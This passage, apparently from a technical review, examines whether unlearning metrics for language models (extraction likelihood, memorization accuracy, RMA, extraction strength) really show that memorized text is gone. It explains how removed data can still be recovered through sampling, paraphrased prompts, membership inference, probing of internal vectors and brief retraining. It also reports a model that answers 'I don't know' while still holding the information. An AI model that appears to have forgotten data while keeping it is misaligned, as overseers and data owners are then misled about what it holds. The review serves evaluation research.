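TOFU also lets researchers replace the threshold. Because they add the fictional authors to the model themselves, they can train a second model without the ones to be forgotten and use its scores as the reference. Dorna and colleagues did this with a combined memorization score, built from ES, EM and two other metrics, in which a higher number means that less remains. The reference model scored 0.31. One method, SimNPO, scored 0.32, while a variant of gradient ascent scored 0.97, which they treat as unlearning too much. A score of 0.97 would pass under the original rule, which sets no lower limit on memorization. But researchers can't easily get such a reference for text from a model's original training data, because they would have to repeat that training.

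### Comparing numbers between papers

Papers can use the same metric name for different formulas. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes extraction likelihood as the average ROUGE score over prefixes of different lengths. ROUGE is a family of scores for the overlap between a generated text and a reference, and the survey presents it as a measure of recall, the share of the reference that the model reproduces. The original EL_n instead divides by the number of n-grams in the output. The two scores will usually be close if the output is as long as the true continuation. But if a model copies ten of 150 remaining tokens and stops, it scores 100% for that prefix under EL_10, while its recall is 1 out of 141 10-grams, or 0.7%.

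Two papers can report different scores for the same model before any unlearning, even when they use the same metric name and the same n. For the unmodified GPT-Neo 1.3B, Jang and colleagues report an EL_10 of 67.6% on texts from the extraction challenge, and Dong and colleagues report 25.9%. Yet Dong and colleagues report a slightly higher MA, 95.3% compared with 92.2%. Testing four prefixes instead of 190 is unlikely to cause so large a gap in EL_10, but a different sample of texts or a different way of generating the continuations might.

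An EL_10 of 4% in one paper therefore can't be compared directly with a threshold of 5.68% from another, although the UNDIAL comparison above did so because no better figures were available. The MA gap in that comparison is wide enough that the MA result still holds, but the EL_10 result may not. Before comparing two papers' results after unlearning, readers can check the papers' scores for the same unmodified model. If those differ widely, the scores after unlearning aren't on the same scale.

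## Does a passing score show that the text cannot be extracted?

A passing score does not show that the text cannot be extracted. A text can pass both thresholds while the model still recites part of it, reproduces it when a program samples many outputs, or answers questions about its contents. Testers can detect some of these cases by applying EL_n and MA more carefully, but others require different tests because both scores depend only on the tokens that the model ranks first.

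### Averages can hide a recited passage

Stopping unlearning once a batch's average meets the threshold, as Jang and colleagues did, can leave individual texts above it. In *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own*, Bărbulescu and Triantafillou ran gradient ascent on GPT-Neo 1.3B with 32 texts from the same extraction challenge until the average MA met the threshold of 33.27%. Five texts still had an MA above 60%, and eight had fallen below 10%.

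They proposed counting such outliers, which are texts whose MA is at least 60% or at most 15% once the average has passed. They also proposed selective gradient ascent, which unlearns only the texts with an MA above 70% and rescores the whole batch after each epoch. When no text is above 70%, it keeps unlearning whichever text has the highest MA until the average meets the threshold. The table gives the average number of outliers per batch, first for ordinary gradient ascent, then for the selective version.

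| GPT-Neo model | Batches of 8 texts | Batches of 16 | Batches of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 2.4 → 0.2 | 5.0 → 1.8 | 9.0 → 3.2 |
| 1.3B | 3.0 → 0.4 | 4.6 → 1.0 | 9.4 → 2.2 |
| 2.7B | 3.6 → 0.6 | 7.0 → 0.8 | 11.6 → 2.0 |

Ordinary gradient ascent left between 28% and 45% of the texts as outliers. The selective version took longer and had mixed effects on the model's performance. For 32 texts on the 1.3B model, it took 29 minutes instead of 20, dialogue F1 was slightly higher (11.2 against 10.4), and classification accuracy was slightly lower (49.5% against 51.5%).

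Bărbulescu and Triantafillou call all the outliers "extractable", but the count doesn't show that they all are. With an MA of 60%, a model may recite more than half the text or almost none of it, depending on where its errors fall. A license notice might also score 60% on a model that never saw that copy of it. But their basic complaint is sound, and it is easy to address by scoring each text separately and reporting the worst score.

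The same thing can happen inside one text, because EL_n averages over prefixes. Suppose a 200-token record ends with a 20-token home address, and the model recites the address once the prefix reaches it but copies nothing before that. Only the last ten of the 190 prefixes in EL_10 produce a match, so EL_10 is 10/190, or 5.3%. This score passes for the 1.3B model (limit 5.68%) and the 2.7B model (5.53%), and narrowly fails for the 125M model (4.99%).

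If the model predicts only the address tokens correctly, MA is 10%. At 1.3B, the record passes if the model also gets at most 46 of the other 179 tokens (26%) right. If it predicted those tokens as well as it predicts unseen text, MA would be 40% and the record would fail. So MA offers some protection here, but not after gradient ascent has pushed accuracy on the rest of the text below the level for unseen text, as it often does.

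An address in the middle of the record is even harder to detect. If it occupies tokens 91 to 110 and the model follows it with 90 tokens of unrelated text, EL_10 is about 0.4%, because the unrelated text fills most of each continuation. A tester who knows which part of the text is sensitive can avoid this problem by scoring that part alone, as Chu and colleagues did with passwords and keys. Otherwise, it would be useful to report the longest run that the model copies from any prefix alongside EL_n.

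### Near misses count as forgotten

Suppose a phone number takes up five tokens, and at each one the model gives the true token a probability of 40% and some wrong token a slightly higher probability. Memorization accuracy (MA) on the number is zero, and greedy decoding never produces it. But a program can also sample, picking each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Each attempt has about a 1% chance of producing the whole number, and 50 attempts have a 40% chance of producing it at least once.

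Lee, Rim and colleagues proposed remnant memorization accuracy (RMA) to catch such cases. It is the average probability that the model gives to each true token:

$$\mathrm{RMA}(x) = \frac{1}{T-1} \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The phone number has an RMA of 0.4. RMA needs no more computation than MA, but it is also an average over the text, so it too can miss a short passage that the model has fully memorized.

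To compare the metrics, they applied unlearning to three copies of GPT-Neo 2.7B and stopped each copy when it reached the threshold for a different metric. Their unlearning method combines gradient ascent with training that keeps the model's predictions on other text close to those of the original model. They then prompted each copy with the first half of a target text, sampled 50 continuations, and measured their overlap with the true second half. Continuations from the copy stopped at the RMA threshold overlapped least. In one example, a software license, the EL_10 copy reproduced the text as far as "obtain a copy of", the MA copy diverged a few words earlier, and the RMA copy diverged after two words.

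This may show only that some copies had more unlearning than others. Lee, Rim and colleagues also report five runs of the same model and method in detail. When EL_10 first met its threshold, MA was between 48.5% and 61.7%, and in four of the five runs it was above its limit of 55.5%. A copy stopped at that point has had less unlearning, so we would expect it to recite more.

The comparison between MA and RMA is harder to interpret. In all five runs, the model that had just met the MA threshold had already met the RMA threshold, so RMA was not the stricter rule. RMA was stricter with OPT 125M, where the models that met the MA threshold still had an RMA of 35.9% to 37.9%, against a limit of 31.0%. A better test would compare models with the same MA but different RMA to see whether sampling recovers more text from those with the higher RMA. The argument for looking at probabilities is good without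 such a test, but the published comparison doesn't separate the effect of the metric from the effect of the threshold.

### The threshold depends on the unseen text

Lee, Rim and colleagues measured an MA threshold of 54.2% for GPT-Neo 1.3B, compared with 33.27% in the original experiments. Their thresholds for the other two model sizes, 48.7% and 55.5%, are also about 20 points above the original ones. A text with an MA of 50% on the 1.3B model would therefore count as forgotten under their threshold but not under the original one.

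They attribute the gap to their unseen text, but this can explain at most part of it, and the rest remains unexplained. They drew the text from a version of the Pile without five collections of books, subtitles and web pages that raised copyright problems. Those collections made up about a quarter of the Pile, so even if the model had predicted every token in them wrongly, leaving them out would have raised the average only from 33% to about 44%. A different way of computing MA is also unlikely to be the cause, since the two studies report almost the same MA for the 1.3B model on the target texts before unlearning (92.1% and 92.2%).

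The choice of thresholds also changes how safe unlearning appears. With the looser thresholds, gradient ascent on the 125M model stopped after about 10 epochs, and dialogue F1 fell from 10.0 to 8.0. In the original experiments, the same method and model ran for about 17 epochs, which left F1 at 2.6.

A tester can reduce this problem by choosing unseen text that resembles the target. For a court notice, the right comparison is other court notices, preferably ones written after the model's training data was collected. An average over code, medical papers and web pages is a poor guide to how well a model should predict any one of them.

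### A score can also be too low

The forgetting rule has no lower limit, so it also passes scores far below those of unseen text, such as the MA of 3.0% in one of the original runs. A score that low is a clue that the text was unlearned, since a model that predicts one particular email unusually badly has probably been trained to do so.

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) included a membership inference attack in *MUSE*, a benchmark for unlearning news articles and the Harry Potter books. They compared the attack's success on each unlearned model with its success on a model retrained without the texts. The attack can do better on the unlearned model if that model's prediction error on the texts is still too low, or if unlearning has made the error abnormally high. Only one of the eight methods they tested avoided severe leakage of this kind. In later tests by Dorna and colleagues, the gradient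 ascent variant that forgot too much scored 0.003 for privacy, on a scale where the retrained model scores 1.

Bărbulescu and Triantafillou tested the effect directly. Their attack compares the model's prediction error on a text with its average error on slightly altered versions of that text, and flags the text if the two errors differ widely in either direction. They used 128 Enron emails as training texts and 128 chat dialogues from another dataset as outside texts. Before unlearning, the attack identified 60% of the emails without flagging any dialogue. After gradient ascent on the emails, it identified 90%.

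Emails and chat dialogues are different kinds of text, which weakens this result. Gradient ascent may have made the model worse at emails in general, which a test with unseen emails would have shown. The attack also recovers none of the wording, since the attacker must already have the text and learns only that it was in the training data. Revealing this may be harmless for a published novel, but not for a patient's record in a model trained on records of people with a particular disease. The obvious fix is to set a lower limit on the score as well, such as the bottom of the range into which most comparable unseen texts fall.

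A model can also pass because unlearning has ruined it. In one run that Lee, Rim and colleagues report, gradient ascent left OPT 2.7B with an EL_10 of 0.7% and an MA of 27.2%, both well below their thresholds, but its F1 was 0.0 on all four dialogue tasks. Low scores therefore mean little unless the tester also reports how well the model still performs other tasks, as most of these studies do.

If a developer runs gradient ascent until both scores pass, the passing scores don't show that the text cannot be extracted. Gradient ascent works on the same predictions that MA counts, so it can lower MA without affecting how the model responds to any other prompt. The scores are still useful for deciding when to stop, but evidence that the text is gone has to come from a test that wasn't used for that decision, such as sampling or rephrased prompts. Dorna and colleagues note that the field has no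 standard for which metrics to use in choosing a model and which to keep for the final evaluation.

### Knowledge can outlast the wording

A model that cannot recite a medical record may still be able to answer the question "What illness does this person have?" EL_n and MA use only the original text as prompts, so neither would detect this remaining knowledge. *MUSE* scores the two abilities separately. One test gives the model the opening of a passage and measures how closely its continuation matches the original. The other asks questions that GPT-4 wrote from the same material. Most of the eight unlearning methods tested reduced both kinds of memorization, to varying degrees, but usually weakened the model's other abilities too.

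Changing the prompt alone can bring information back. Dorna and colleagues cite earlier work in which paraphrasing the input raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models as much as tenfold.

The last step of a language model turns an internal vector, a long list of numbers, into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and then turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so two internal vectors that differ only in a way that shifts all the scores equally produce the same output. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) proves that the vector can therefore still encode a fact when the output reveals nothing about it. EL_n, MA and RMA use only the output, so they can't detect such a fact.

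They then tested real models by training a small decoder on the internal vectors at each layer. They trained it on part of the material to be forgotten and tested it on the rest. One question was in which year the broadcaster Paul O'Grady had hosted a stag party, and the correct answer was 2005. Models treated with three existing unlearning methods produced 2004, 2001 and 2000, but the decoder, reading a layer close to the output, recovered 2005 from all three. Brief further training on a small part of the removed articles also restored much of the information in models treated with existing methods.

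How much this matters depends on who has access to the model. Anyone who downloads an open model can read its internal vectors and retrain it, while someone who can only send prompts to a commercial service can do neither. For a copyright holder who objects to the model printing whole pages, verbatim copying may be the right thing to measure, even if the model can still answer questions about the plot.

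### How reliable are scores of this kind?

Two studies have tested unlearning metrics on models whose training history the researchers knew. Dorna and colleagues tested 12 metrics, and *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested 20. Both included MA, under the name exact memorization, and extraction strength (ES), which depends on how much of a text the model needs to finish the rest. Neither included EL_n, so its reliability on these tests is unknown.

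Faithfulness measures how well a metric distinguishes models that learned some information from models that didn't. The researchers trained 30 models of each kind, in varied formats. The faithfulness score is the chance that a random model from the first group gets a higher value on the metric than a random model from the second, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

To measure relearning robustness, the researchers take a model that a metric has classed as unlearned and train it on the removed material for one epoch. They do the same with a model that never saw the material. The metric should rise about equally in both if the information was gone. If it rises much faster in the unlearned model, some of the information was probably still there. The 2025 and 2026 formulas for this score differ. If the metric rises by 0.3 in the unlearned model and by 0.1 in the other, the 2025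 formula gives 0.33 and the 2026 formula gives 0.5. If the rises are reversed, the 2025 formula gives a perfect 1, because it penalizes only fast recovery, and the 2026 formula again gives 0.5.

| Metric | Faithfulness, 2025 | Faithfulness, 2026 | Relearning, 2025 | Relearning, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MA (exact memorization) | 0.90 | 0.817 | 0.59 | 0.605 |
| ES | 0.92 | 0.891 | 0.68 | 0.770 |

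ES did better than MA in every comparison. In the 2026 study, MA ranked the wrong model first in about 18% of pairs, and ES did so in about 11%. Under the 2026 formula, a relearning score of 0.605 means the metric changed about 2.3 times as much in one model as in the other. A low MA is therefore fairly good evidence that a model doesn't currently produce the answers, but much weaker evidence that it would have to learn them from scratch.

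Lee, Kim and Jo obtained better results with their own metric, which scored 0.971 for faithfulness and 0.900 for relearning. It copies internal vectors from the unlearned model into the original model and checks whether the original can still produce the answer from them. It gives the unlearned model 0 if the information is intact and 1 if it is as absent as in a model that never saw it. A model trained to reply "I don't know" to questions about the removed material scored 0.076, so it still contained most of the information it had been trained to withhold.

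Both studies ran these tests on one model design with about a billion parameters and one dataset, TOFU, which consists of short answers about fictional authors. The models had learned those answers through brief fine-tuning. Jang and colleagues designed their procedure for 200-token passages that appeared many times in hundreds of gigabytes of training text, and MA might behave differently on those.
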